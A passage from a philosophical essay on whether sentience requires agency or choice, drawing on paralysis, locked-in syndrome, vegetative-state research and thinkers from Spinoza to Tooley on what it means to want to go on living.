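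Godfrey-Smith would accept that a model isn't enough. In his account of felt experience, organisms acquired something like a point of view as they evolved into agents, because acting well requires keeping track of one's surroundings and what one needs from them. The felt side comes from the particular ways nervous systems work, such as rhythmic patterns of activity across large groups of neurons. He doubts that another system would share everything that matters about a brain just because it produced the same behaviour.

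Each part can exist without the other. Plants have agency but no neurons, so he doubts that they feel anything. Lab-grown brain tissue can develop some of the large-scale rhythms found in human brains, but it has no body to control, no senses and no way of acting. He describes these rhythms as occurring without any subjectivity.

This division explains why most of the plausible cases of feeling are animals that move around and have brains. It doesn't yet explain the most mysterious part of the question, which is why rhythms in neurons should make a point of view felt. Godfrey-Smith is also a gradualist, and expects some simple animals to have something for which "felt experience" is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong as a term.

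He also separates two parts of every choice, information about the situation and a preference about what to get from it. For a time he wondered whether insects might feel their perceptions but not their evaluations. He now takes this less seriously, partly because of the bumblebee experiment, but still thinks it is possible in principle. Such an insect would see a flower and fly towards it without feeling whatever made the flower attractive. It would feel its perceptions and make choices, but it wouldn't be sentient in the narrow sense.

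### Imagining what would happen

On a more demanding view, consciousness requires a model of the results of one's possible actions. A bee might choose between flowers without imagining the results of visiting each one.

In *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018), the neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from the free energy principle, the theory behind the Pong experiment. In this theory, "surprise" means being in a state that is unusual for that kind of thing, such as a fish being on dry land. Even a virus avoids surprise in this sense, so avoiding surprise can't be what makes something conscious. Friston proposes that consciousness appears when a system also models the future and selects the action with the least surprising expected outcome. A virus can't do this, but a person can compare several possible futures before choosing one.

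He infers that viruses aren't conscious, though he loosely includes them among "sentient creatures". He also uses the theory to explain sleep and anaesthesia. He thinks that in these states a person's model no longer extends into the future and becomes as limited as a virus's.

Friston's main subject is self-consciousness. He argues that the consciousness he describes necessarily involves self-consciousness, because a planner has to represent itself as the cause of its actions. He mentions pain and gut feelings only briefly. A baby with colic probably isn't comparing possible futures, but that is no reason to doubt that it is in pain. So the theory may be better at explaining how someone can worry about future pain than why pain feels bad.

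In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) develop the same idea using three imaginary creatures. The simplest, which they describe as "locked in a perpetual present", resembles *E. coli*. It expects to be surrounded by nutrients. It swims straight ahead when what it senses is getting closer to that expectation, and tumbles when it isn't.

They then give the creature an internal clock and let it learn slower patterns. If the water becomes colder and thicker every night, making swimming harder, the creature can learn to do the work that takes the most energy during the day and to slow down before evening, even on an evening that is still warm. It anticipates the future but doesn't compare possible actions.

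The most sophisticated version can. If sunlight might dry up its food, it can simulate a sunny world and a shady one, work out what swimming or tumbling would lead to in each, and judge which world is more like its own. It scores each plan by adding two kinds of uncertainty:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

The creature chooses the plan with the lowest total of risk and ambiguity. Risk is how far the outcomes it expects from a plan differ from the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is how poorly its observations under that plan would indicate the true state of the world. A hiker lost in fog might therefore climb a hill that isn't on her way home, because the view from the top would show her where she is.

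Corcoran and colleagues offer this as a criterion for cognition, however, and don't claim that their third creature would feel anything. They point out that perception and learning, as they define them, can happen without conscious experience. They also don't rule out bacteria or plants in advance, and would count *E. coli* as cognitive if it turned out to seek information to plan its movements. So far, they find evidence of this kind of planning in rodents, primates and members of the crow family.

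If consciousness required such planning, many animals that seem able to suffer would probably not be conscious. It seems more likely that only some feeling animals can plan. Ginsburg and Jablonka's unlimited associative learning would be a less demanding link between feeling and choice, because an animal can learn what to approach and avoid without imagining possible futures.

### Does everything that feels have to be able to choose?

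Even if one of these theories is right and feeling evolved because it helped animals choose, it doesn't follow that every being that feels can choose. A trait does not always do what it evolved to do in every individual that has it. A heart in cardiac arrest is still a heart, though it has stopped pumping blood, and most sperm never fertilise an egg. Similarly, an injured person might still be able to feel after losing the ability to act on what they feel.

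A whole species can also keep a trait after it has stopped being useful. When people are cold, tiny muscles pull the hairs on their skin upright, which helps furry mammals keep warm but does almost nothing for us. Similarly, if an animal that chose its food had descendants that lived permanently inside a host that fed them, natural selection might eventually remove their feelings along with their choices. But that might take a very long time, and until then they would feel without having much to decide.

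Feeling may also have functions other than guiding particular choices. After an electric shock, sea slugs and fly larvae become more sensitive to all sorts of stimuli for a while. Godfrey-Smith compares this to an anxious mood and thinks it might be a very faint form of feeling. He accepts that the state helps guide action, but isn't sure it affects which goals the animal pursues, as pain might. If these animals do feel something, the feeling may simply put their whole body on alert.

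We also can't safely infer the converse, that whatever chooses must feel. Feathers help birds fly, but flying doesn't require feathers, since bats fly with skin stretched between their fingers. Similarly, even if vertebrates use pleasure to compare their options, other animals could use some unfelt process. Cabanac himself describes the adding up of pleasures as "hardly conscious", so on his account people feel the cold and enjoy the game but are barely aware of comparing them. If the comparison can be largely unfelt, we need a further reason to think that what it compares must be felt.

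He also cites evidence that researchers can give sleeping or anaesthetised animals an aversion to a food. This suggests that a bad event can change the value of a food without the animal feeling the event when it happens. Feeling may still play a part in what the animal chooses, because it may well feel disgust when it later tastes the food.

These theories are also difficult to use as an argument that choosing requires feeling. Natural selection can favour feeling because it improves choices only if animals already select between actions in some cruder way, which would mean that some animals once chose without feeling. Choice and feeling could instead have developed together in steps so small that neither clearly came first, but none of these theories shows that they did.

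## Can a being feel while unable to decide or act?

Even if feeling evolved to guide choice, someone might still feel after losing the ability to act. But some theories of feeling seem to rule this out. If enjoying something means wanting it, and wanting it means being ready to go after it, then a being that can't act can't enjoy anything.

### An argument that feeling and agency go together

In *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, Wilcox (2020) argues that all sentient beings are agents and all agents are sentient. He defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, which is more than minimal agency but doesn't require deliberation.

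Wilcox starts from "attitudinal" theories of pleasure, which hold that an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants it for its own sake. Suppose a cherry grower wants to taste a cherry only to find out whether her crop is ripe. On these theories, the taste doesn't please her, because she doesn't want it for its own sake. Pleasure comes from satisfying a desire of that kind, which Wilcox calls a final desire. If so, any being that feels pleasure has desires.

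A desire can't guide action without some information about how to satisfy it. Many philosophers doubt that animals have beliefs, so Wilcox relies on something simpler, such as a cognitive map, which represents where things are without using words. People use these maps too. For example, someone might go straight to an object in their messy office but be unable to describe over the phone where it is. Wilcox cites evidence that rats, birds, turtles and fish have such maps. An animal that wants food and has a map of where food is has a reason to go there, and if it goes for that reason, it acts intentionally.

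A being can act for a reason without thinking about that reason. A professional tennis player has no time to deliberate during a rally and may be unable to explain her shots afterwards, yet we can still sensibly ask why she played a bad one. Some philosophers object that real agents must be able to reflect on their reasons and endorse or reject them. Wilcox replies that reflection raises the same problem. If an animal lacks control because its strongest desire always determines what it does, then so does a person whose strongest reason always determines which desire she endorses.

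Wilcox argues in the other direction, from agency to feeling. People open the fridge because they want food, not just to open it. They may want the food for some further reason, but eventually there must be something they want for its own sake, or they would have no motive to start. So every agent has a final desire. Satisfying final desires feels pleasant, Wilcox says, so every agent can feel.

That last step is the weakest. Even if wanting an experience makes it pleasant, it doesn't follow that satisfying a desire creates an experience where there was none. A woman might want her granddaughter to be happy in fifty years. If the woman has died by then and her granddaughter is happy, the woman's desire is satisfied but gives her no pleasure. Similarly, an agent that never had experiences might satisfy its desires and feel nothing.

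The argument that feeling implies agency is better, but it shows at most that a feeling being has motives, not that it can act on them.

### Pain as a command

Colin Klein, who developed the theory of insect experience with Barron, connects pain with action more directly. In *What the Body Commands* (2015), he argues that pain is a command to protect part of the body. On this view, the pain of a sprained ankle means something more like "don't put weight on this" than "this is damaged". This would explain why pain reliably motivates people, whereas knowing about an injury often doesn't.

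Klein also uses this view to explain pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people with certain brain injuries say they feel pain but don't mind it. He thinks they still receive the command but no longer care about their bodies in the way that normally makes it motivating.

Klein's theory treats pain as a command to protect part of the body. This doesn't imply that only agents feel pain, because we can give commands to people who can't obey them. An officer might order a soldier to stand up without realising that his legs are broken. Similarly, many people who have lost an arm feel pain in the missing hand, which they can't protect. The theory implies at most that a being in pain has some system that such commands could guide, and that system might have lost its connection to the muscles.

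### The Weather Watchers

The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and "profoundly interested in the local weather", in a description quoted by Atheist Ethicist's blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018). They have sensations, emotions and desires, but they have never been able to behave in any way and aren't even disposed to. A Weather Watcher might dread hail, but it would never flinch from it. The example fits Strawson's general view. His *Mental Reality* (1994) defines a being with a mind as one that is capable of experience, whatever it does.

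Many philosophers would deny that the Weather Watchers have desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about. As Atheist Ethicist reports, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker defend a theory of this kind, in which people can desire something only if there is some action that they don't regard as useless for getting it.

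That rule doesn't fit human desires well. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) points out that bereaved people want someone back while knowing that nothing they do will help. Döring and Eker could call this a wish rather than a desire, but a wish that comes true can please us as much as getting something we worked for. If pleasure can depend on wishes, Wilcox's argument doesn't show that feeling pleasure requires being able to act, because we can wish for things we can do nothing about.

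Milligan follows Strawson in rejecting another reply, that the Weather Watchers are disposed to act because they would act if they had muscles. If a thing's dispositions included what it would do after being turned into an agent, then a pile of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the opera, because it would applaud if someone assembled it into an opera lover.

Wilcox answers that sentient beings always seem to have some desires that necessarily motivate them, such as those for food and water. This is plausible for the animals we know, but it doesn't show that a being without such desires would feel nothing. A Weather Watcher could absorb water through its roots, as an oak does, without wanting it.

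Atheist Ethicist objects instead that we would have no reason to attribute desires to something that never acted. Similarly, a force that an equal and opposite force always cancelled out might exist, but we would have no reason to believe in it. This is a good point about evidence, because we could never tell a Weather Watcher from an unfeeling plant by watching it. But the Weather Watcher would still know that it was enjoying the sun.

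So feeling doesn't by definition require behaviour. It is much less clear that such beings could exist, since natural selection couldn't favour their feelings through any effect on behaviour. The beings in the example could also still have a lot of agency. Milligan notes that Strawson is concerned only with public behaviour, so a Weather Watcher might still do mental arithmetic. We can try to imagine a simpler one that enjoys the sun and never directs its own thoughts, but anyone who thinks feeling requires mental action will doubt that we have succeeded.

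### Awake but paralysed

People can come close to the Weather Watchers' situation for a short time. In the 1940s, anaesthetists began using curare, a plant poison that blocks signals from nerves to muscles, to relax patients during surgery. Some thought it might also dull awareness. The Curious Clinicians podcast episode *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* describes how Scott Smith tested this on himself. His colleagues injected him with purified curare on 10 January 1946 and monitored his brain activity, ready to help him breathe. Smith and colleagues reported in 1947 that he couldn't move, but he stayed conscious, could still feel pain, and afterwards remembered what had happened.

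Being paralysed while awake can also be very unpleasant. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a newsletter from Higher Plane of Anesthesia, reports that anxiety was common among volunteers in a later study. One of them, who knew exactly what was happening, said, "I honestly felt that I was going to die". One drug made people feel extremely heavy, while another made them feel just as if they were lying comfortably at rest.

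The experiments show that a person can have strong feelings, good or bad, without being able to move. But the paralysed volunteers could still try to move, count the seconds or plan what to say later. Milligan calls a paralysed person an incapacitated agent, and thinks paralysis is frustrating partly because the person is still disposed to act. The experiments therefore don't refute the claim that feeling requires some kind of agency.

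Researchers can easily mistake paralysis for unconsciousness. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from six healthy volunteers in three states: awake and able to move, awake but paralysed, and paralysed under deep sedation. They trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary wakefulness from sedation, then tested it on the recordings from volunteers who were awake but paralysed.

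The classifier's results depended on which feature of the recordings it used. When it used a popular measure of how complex the brain's electrical signals are, it classified people as unaware in every recording made while they were awake but paralysed. When it used the strength of alpha waves, a rhythm of about ten cycles a second, it was right 93 per cent of the time, though that figure is very uncertain because there were only six volunteers. The failures suggest that some supposed measures of awareness partly measure electrical activity from muscles in the head and face, which paralysis removes.

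### Well-being in locked-in syndrome

Paralysis from curare wears off, but people with locked-in syndrome may live for years able to move little more than their eyes. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of members of a French association for people with the condition. Respondents rated their well-being on a scale from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before they became locked in. Of the 65 who gave usable ratings, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Those who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier.

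The survey probably overstates how happy locked-in people are, because only 91 of the 168 people invited replied, and those who were very ill or miserable may have been less likely to reply. Even so, it shows that people with almost no control over their bodies can have a rich range of good and bad feelings. The respondents also clearly had goals and could act on them, since they were able to communicate their answers.

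Wilcox says that locked-in people are agents even apart from this, because they can act mentally, for example by doing arithmetic in their heads or trying to remember a friend's birthday. This is convincing for locked-in syndrome, because trying to remember something seems to be an action. But if mental acts count, his thesis no longer predicts much about what a feeling being can do in the world.

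### People who lose the will to act

Some people with brain injuries can move but hardly ever start to. In akinetic mutism, a person is awake and may follow others with their eyes, but barely moves or speaks. Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who developed the condition after a stroke. After she recovered, she said she had been able to follow conversations but had felt no will to reply, because her mind had been "empty" and nothing had "mattered".

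The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described a related condition called auto-activation deficit. It usually follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select and start actions. These patients may do nothing for hours, and when asked what they were thinking about, they often say they were thinking about nothing. Yet when prompted, they can hold a conversation or solve problems, and some score normally on intelligence tests. They soon return to doing nothing once the prompting stops.

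They seem to have lost the ability to start things on their own, while keeping most of the abilities they would use once they had started. Their emotions also tend to be flat, so someone could argue that they feel less because they have less agency. If their feelings were still intense, they would be a strong counterexample to the claim that feeling requires initiative.

An experiment by Liane Schmidt and colleagues (2008) makes that explanation less likely. They used a task like the one in which people squeezed a handle for pounds and pennies. Thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit could squeeze harder or more gently when told to, but didn't squeeze harder for larger sums of money. Their sweating, a sign of emotional arousal, still varied with the amount at stake, much as it did in patients with Parkinson's disease. Some part of them still evaluated the money, although this no longer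 affected how hard they squeezed.

The experiment suggests that the brain can evaluate a reward without turning that evaluation into effort. If feeling depends on the evaluation, people who lose their motivation may still feel. But people can sweat without feeling anything, so the experiment doesn't show that the larger sums excited the patients.

These conditions are evidence that a being can feel without being able to start acting on its own, but they don't refute the claim that it must be able to act when prompted. The woman with akinetic mutism challenges that second claim more, because for a time she didn't respond even to other people's questions. She remembered understanding them, so she was conscious, but a mind in which nothing matters may contain very little that feels good or bad. Her case therefore supports the claim that felt experience can continue without the will to act more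 strongly than it supports the same claim about sentience in the narrow sense.

### Decisions detected in a scanner

Doctors often infer awareness from evidence of decisions. They have traditionally diagnosed a vegetative state in patients who open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but show no voluntary behaviour. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman with this diagnosis, five months after a car accident. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through her house. Each request produced activity in the same brain areas as it did in healthy volunteers. The team concluded that she had decided to cooperate and so was conscious.

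In later work by Owen's group, patients answered questions by imagining tennis for yes and the house for no. Birch told the 80,000 Hours podcast that clear answers from some patients are pretty good evidence that they are aware.

Such patients aren't rare. In a 2024 study, Yelena Bodien and colleagues tested 353 adults with disorders of consciousness using brain scans, electrical recordings or both. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands, 60, or 25 per cent, had brain activity showing that they followed them.

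Klein doubts that this activity shows intentional agency. In *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State* (2017), he argues that the patients may resemble people with severe akinetic mutism, who have difficulty forming intentions and sticking to them. A command might trigger the imagery without the patient deciding to cooperate. Yet he thinks these patients are probably conscious.

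If Klein is right, the scans may show people who feel but hardly decide anything. His interpretation is plausible when someone responds briefly to a single command, but less so when she answers a series of questions correctly, because she has to remember which task means yes and choose between the two tasks each time.

### Why failing the test shows little

A patient can fail Owen's test for many reasons unrelated to feeling. She might be deaf, asleep or unable to understand speech, or she might lose concentration before the scanner picks up a clear signal. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could visibly follow commands at the bedside, and the brain test detected this ability in only 43 of them (38 per cent).

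Suppose the test misses aware patients at the same rate, 62 per cent, and no unaware patient passes. If the probability that a patient was aware was 50 per cent beforehand, failing the test would lower it to about 38 per cent. We would probably learn even less than that from a failure, because patients who show no response at the bedside may have worse injuries and find the task harder.

Feeling pain also requires much less than imagining a game of tennis on request. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors thought she was in a vegetative state and assumed she didn't need pain relief. When she recovered, she wrote that she had been aware, needed pain relief and wanted people to explain what they were doing to her. In 1994 an influential task force had confidently concluded that vegetative patients can't feel pain because the necessary parts of the cortex are inactive. Birch objects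 that midbrain structures, which are sufficient for feeling according to some theories, often still work in these patients.

Testing for awareness through commands can only find feeling in people who can still do something in response, so the patients it identifies will always seem to support the view that feeling and agency go together. Anyone who feels but can't respond will look the same as someone who feels nothing. We may never find out that they felt anything unless they recover and remember it, as Bainbridge did.

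### Newborns and isolated brain tissue

Newborn babies are a more familiar test of what feeling requires. They don't deliberate, but they can learn to control some of what happens to them. Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer found in 1980 that babies less than three days old would change the rhythm of their sucking to hear their mother's recorded voice instead of another woman's.

Goal-directed action, as the experiments on rats define it, seems to appear much later. Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Dickinson (2008) let young children touch pictures on a screen to play video clips, then showed one of the clips until the children were tired of it. The older children chose that clip less often afterward. Those under about two kept choosing it as much as before, as if from habit. Perhaps the test was too hard for them, or they weren't tired enough of the clip. But nobody would conclude from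 this result that a one-year-old can't feel pain. So if sentience requires agency, it must be a simpler kind than goal-directed action in this sense.

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Tim Bayne, Seth and Marcello Massimini consider cases where feeling would have even less connection to action. They define an island of awareness as a conscious system that gets no information from the senses or the body and can't affect either. They think one might exist in brain tissue grown in a laboratory, in an animal's brain kept working outside its body, or in a living person after surgery for severe epilepsy. In one such operation, surgeons disconnect much of one half of the brain from the rest but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient can still talk afterward, but couldn't report anything the disconnected half felt.

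The surgical case seems the most likely of these, because the tissue was part of a conscious person's brain until the operation. But in a 2025 paper, Michele Colombo and colleagues reported slow waves like those of deep sleep in the disconnected cortex of patients who were awake. This is some evidence against an island of awareness, because people woken from deep sleep often report no experience, though they sometimes report dreams.

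Laboratory-grown tissue would be a stronger counterexample because it has never been part of anything that acted, but we have much less reason to think it feels anything. The cultured neurons that Kagan and colleagues connected to the game Pong could move the paddle, whereas most grown tissue has no output. For now, islands of awareness are a serious possibility but not an established case of feeling without agency.

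### Does some form of agency always remain?

Someone who thinks sentience requires agency can answer most of these cases by pointing to mental action. This works for paralysed volunteers and people with locked-in syndrome, and probably for the patients who answered questions in a scanner. It is less convincing for newborns. They may be able to keep their attention on a face, but it is hard to say whether they direct it or the face holds it. If attention of that kind counts as action, feeling and agency will nearly always go together, but only because almost any mental activity then counts as agency.

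Another answer is that a being can feel only if it has been an agent at some time. This covers people with akinetic mutism, and it would cover a disconnected half of the brain if that turned out to feel something. But suppose a baby is born completely paralysed. It would be absurd to deny her an anaesthetic during surgery on the grounds that she had never done anything. What she feels depends on the current state of her brain and body, and her history matters only through its effects on them.

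A defender might then say that the baby belongs to a kind of animal that normally acts, as a cat born without a tail belongs to a kind that normally has one. This version is the hardest to refute with real people, because every human being belongs to such a kind. It may even be true that feeling exists only in kinds of animals that evolved to act. Even then, an individual could feel something throughout her life without being able to do anything about it. This defence would also rule out feeling in laboratory-grown tissue for a strange reason, which is that the tissue doesn't belong to a kind of animal. To know whether the tissue could suffer, we would need to find out what was happening in it.

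No real case refutes the claim that sentience requires minimal agency, either. Smith couldn't breathe for himself, but his kidneys still regulated his blood, and people in a vegetative state still digest food and fight infections. But all of these people were alive when studied, so the cases can't show whether self-regulation is part of what makes feeling possible or only keeps the brain alive. A brain outside its body would be a better test. If pumps and filters did nearly all of its regulating and there were still good evidence that it felt something, even this version of the claim would be harder to defend, though its defenders could point out that each cell was maintaining itself.

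## Must wanting to go on living involve a deliberate decision?

While Smith lay paralysed by curare, his kidneys kept filtering his blood. He may have felt afraid, and he presumably hoped to survive. Before the experiment, he may also have weighed the risk of dying. Any of these could lead us to say he wanted to live, but only weighing the risk involves deliberation.

### Four meanings of "wanting to live"

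Suppose a gazelle runs from a cheetah and escapes. If we say it ran because it wanted to live, we could mean four different things.

When we say that a gazelle running from a cheetah wants to go on living, we might mean only that running away helps keep it alive. Life-preserving behaviour of this kind doesn't require any feeling. If the cheetah scratches the gazelle, blood clotting helps keep it alive too.

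We might mean that the gazelle had a felt urge, such as fear, that tends to keep it alive. Gazelles are mammals, so it was very probably afraid. But it was afraid of the cheetah and wanted to get away. Fear can protect an animal's life even when the animal isn't afraid of dying, just as hunger makes people eat when they aren't thinking about starvation.

We might also mean that the gazelle wanted to go on living. Running away is poor evidence of this, because fear of the cheetah is enough to explain it. In *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, Bradley discusses a cow that jumped a fence on the way to a slaughterhouse and ran a long way. He thinks it is reasonable to explain this by saying that the cow wanted to live. But the place or the people might simply have frightened it.

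Dangers that aren't frightening would be a better test of whether an animal wants to go on living. A woman who learns that her water contains a tasteless poison stops drinking it, even if she is thirsty and the water looks clean, because she wants to stay alive and knows that drinking it would kill her. A gazelle would keep drinking, but since nobody can tell it about the poison, this doesn't prove that it lacks a desire to live. The example shows how hard it is to find evidence of that desire in an animal.

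Finally, deciding to live might mean making a considered decision, by weighing reasons for and against going on. A person with failing kidneys does this when she thinks about what years of dialysis would be like and concludes that they would be worth it. The gazelle almost certainly made no such decision. It may have chosen whether to swerve left or right, but that was a choice about how to escape.

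The table shows which of these a virus, an oak, a bee, a dog and an adult human seem to have.

| | Life-preserving behaviour | Felt urges that preserve life | Desire to go on living | Considered decision to live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Only in appearance | No evidence | No evidence | No |
| Oak | Yes | Very little evidence | No evidence | No |
| Bee | Yes | Possibly | No evidence | No |
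| Dog | Yes | Almost certainly | Unclear | No |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Usually | Occasionally |

A virus particle does nothing to maintain itself, and the phage's apparent goal is to copy its genes. An oak closes the pores in its leaves during a drought, but we have little reason to think it feels thirsty. Bees may well have moods and feel pain, though nothing they do suggests they think about their own future.

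Honeybees also show that an urge doesn't always benefit the animal that has it. When a worker stings a mammal, her barbed sting sticks in its skin, and she dies from tearing herself away. Natural selection has favoured this because it protects the colony. If she feels something like anger when she attacks, that urge doesn't preserve her life.

Dogs almost certainly feel fear, hunger and pain. Whether they want to go on living depends on what that desire requires, and philosophers disagree about this. Adult humans can want to live in all four ways, but they rarely decide to. Someone who looks both ways before crossing the road usually hasn't first considered whether to stay alive.

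### Striving without knowledge

In *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza makes wanting to live far more basic than any decision. He argues that only something external can destroy a thing, because nothing in a thing's definition contradicts what it is. From this he infers that everything, as far as it can, "endeavours to persist in its own being". He adds that this endeavour is the thing's actual essence and has no time limit, since a thing whose own power made it end after a fixed period would contain the cause of its own destruction.

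This argument has a gap, because even if a pebble contains nothing that could destroy it, it needn't be striving to persist. It may just stay as it is until something breaks it. The premise that things contain nothing that could destroy them is doubtful too. In a human embryo, the cells between the future fingers destroy themselves with their own enzymes, which is partly how the fingers separate. Spinoza could reply that signals from other cells cause this, but the dying cells still contain the enzymes that destroy them. His claim is more plausible if we limit it to living things, just as Jonas claimed only that organisms have an interest in their own continuation.

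Spinoza calls the striving of mind and body together "appetite", and defines desire as "appetite with consciousness thereof". Someone who is hungry and aware of it therefore has a desire, even if they haven't considered whether eating is a good idea. He also holds that we judge a thing good because we want it, rather than the other way round.

So when the woman with kidney failure concludes that her life is worth the dialysis, Spinoza would say that she already wanted to live and that her conclusion expresses that desire. He thinks people are easily misled about such decisions because they are aware of their actions but not of what causes them. A baby believes it freely desires milk, he says, and a drunk man believes he freely chooses to say things he will later regret.

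Spinoza seems right about most cases. A swimmer in trouble struggles for air without first judging that life is good. But judgement sometimes seems to come first. A man with severe depression may feel no urge to live and still make himself eat because he promised his sister he would. Spinoza could reply that the man must also be striving to keep his promise. But if we assume a prior striving behind every judgement, no case could count against the theory.

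Arthur Schopenhauer took the idea further in *The World as Will and Representation* (1818). He thought that everything in nature is fundamentally a blind will, which appears in living things as the will to live, and that knowledge is a late addition that serves this will. He pointed out that a young bird building its first nest has no idea that the nest is for eggs. A male stag beetle larva hollows out a larger hole than a female, which leaves room for horns it has never seen.

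Schopenhauer thought the will to live is just as blind in people. He believed that an honest assessment would show that life isn't worth living, so he concluded that people's attachment to life can't come from having assessed it. We can accept that conclusion without sharing his pessimism. Most people would be terrified of drowning, whatever they believed about the value of their lives.

Schopenhauer's animal examples show that behaviour can serve an end the animal knows nothing about, but not that the animal wants that end. Natural selection explains the extra room for the beetle's horns, because males without that room would leave fewer descendants. Schopenhauer argued that we know the will from the inside in ourselves and should recognise it in the rest of nature. But what we know from the inside includes felt urges, so the comparison is weakest for plants, where we have the least evidence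 of feeling.

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, denies that plants want anything. He accepts that trees aren't mere things like rocks, because they grow according to their own nature. But he argues that a desire involves something like belief. An animal that wants one thing in order to get another must at least expect the first to lead to the second. Even an animal that wants something for its own sake must take what is in front of it to be that kind of thing. Feinberg wouldn't say that a creature had a desire if it came into existence "wound up" to pursue something but had no beliefs about it.

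Feinberg also separates two meanings of "need". A car needs petrol because it won't run without it, but running out does the car no harm. When we say that a child needs a meal, we usually mean that going without would be bad for her. Feinberg thinks that trees need water only in the way that cars need petrol. This seems too strong, since an oak uses water to keep itself going and a car doesn't use petrol that way. But he is right that needing something isn't the same as wanting it, since a person may need a vitamin she has never heard of.

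Feinberg is less consistent about what separates living things from mere things. He says mere things have no "conative life", meaning no desires or strivings, but he counts "latent tendencies" and "direction of growth" as part of such a life, along with conscious wishes. Trees clearly have a direction of growth, so by this list they have a conative life. His later argument avoids the problem by requiring belief, but it may exclude too much. A hungry newborn might feel a longing without any idea of what would satisfy it. Feinberg allows that this could be a primitive form of consciousness, though not a desire. But the longing would still be a felt urge that helps keep the baby alive, and it would be odd to say the baby doesn't want anything.

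### Can an animal want something without taking a stand on it?

Some philosophers think that fear and hunger merely cause animals to act, whereas a person can reflect on these feelings and decide whether to act on them. Harry Frankfurt gave a precise account of this difference in 1971, but his account doesn't imply that animals have no real wants.

Frankfurt distinguishes between wanting something and wanting to have a desire. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary of his view, describes his example of a psychologist who treats people with drug addictions. She might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand her patients better, without wanting the craving to make her take it. Frankfurt calls wanting a desire to determine what one does a "second-order volition". He thinks that persons have second-order volitions. He calls beings that have desires but no second-order volitions "wantons",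 and he includes animals and very young children among them.

Frankfurt compares two men with an addiction, both of whom crave a drug and also want to stop taking it. One wants to act on his desire to stop, and feels defeated when he takes the drug instead. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on, but he wants the drug as much as the first man does. Wantons can even deliberate about how to get what they want.

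Similarly, an animal could want to live without having any view about whether it should. Frankfurt was trying to explain what makes someone a person with a free will, and that may well require taking a stand on one's desires. Having a desire doesn't require this, because a being must already have a desire before it can take a stand on it.

A person can want to go on living even when she has decided against it. Someone exhausted by illness might decide to refuse further treatment and still be terrified of dying. If wanting to live were the same as deciding to live, we couldn't describe her conflict.

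### Why deliberation can't come first every time

Another argument for requiring deliberation is that acting for a reason may depend on having considered what to do. The cheetah makes the gazelle run, but without deliberation the gazelle may not be running for a reason. If so, a fleeing animal may have urges but not the kind of wanting that explains why a person acts.

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder show that acting for a reason can't always require deliberating first. Deliberating is itself something we do voluntarily and for reasons. The woman considering dialysis, for example, sits down to think because so much depends on her choice. If she had to deliberate before doing anything for a reason, she would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to deliberate about that, so she could never start.

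So people must be able to think and act for reasons without first deliberating. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that deliberation depends on more basic processes that go on all the time and are neither deliberative nor voluntary. Deliberation makes those processes work better in difficult situations but doesn't replace them.

One could reply that deliberation isn't always voluntary. People sometimes lie awake considering a decision they would much rather not think about. Deliberation that simply happens to us needn't have an earlier deliberation behind it. But then it is hard to see why it should turn an urge into a real want. If the problem with fear is that it arises without our choosing it, involuntary deliberation has the same problem.

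Arpaly and Schroeder think a similar problem arises for the weaker requirement that someone acts for a reason only if they could have deliberated. The regress seems less damaging here, because the endless series of deliberations only has to be possible. Even so, it is unclear why an unused ability should determine whether someone is acting for a reason now. Two people might snatch their children away from a fire in exactly the same way, and both because their child is in danger, even if one could have thought it over and the other was too frightened to.

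Others require the agent to recognise something as a reason, but not to deliberate. McAninch (2015) calls this the guidance condition and says it is meant to ensure that the agent is actively involved in what she does. He reports that critics find a regress here too. If recognising a reason is itself an act we perform for a reason, we would first have to recognise that further reason, and so on. Defenders could avoid this by saying that recognition sometimes just happens, as when someone sees smoke and immediately takes it as a reason to leave. But the condition is then much easier to meet and no longer supports the claim that wanting requires a decision.

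The regress argument shows that a lack of deliberation doesn't prevent gazelles from acting for reasons, but not that they actually do so. That may depend on something simpler, such as whether their behaviour would change if the value of its outcome changed. The experiments with rats and spoiled food tested for this kind of change.

### Does wanting to live require a concept of oneself?

An animal might not need to deliberate and still be unable to want to go on living, because it has no idea of its life as something that could continue. Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, makes this argument as part of a case that newborn babies lack a right to life. His claim about desire can be separated from that conclusion, and it goes like this:

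1. To want something is to want some statement to be true. "He wants an apple" is short for something like "he wants it to be the case that he eats an apple soon".
2. Nobody can want a statement to be true without understanding it, and understanding it requires having the concepts in it.
3. So a being can want to go on existing as a subject of experiences only if it has the concept of such a subject and believes that it is one.

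Tooley says "subject of experiences" because he thinks survival of the body isn't what matters to people. He imagines a future technology that replaces all of someone's memories, beliefs and personality with different ones. The body would still be alive, but he thinks we would say the person had been destroyed. If he is right, people who want to go on living want something different from what a bacterium achieves by maintaining itself.

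Tooley doesn't think behaviour is enough for desire. A machine that searches for a socket when its battery runs low has a desire to recharge only if "desire" just means a tendency to behave in a certain way. He prefers to connect desires with consciousness.

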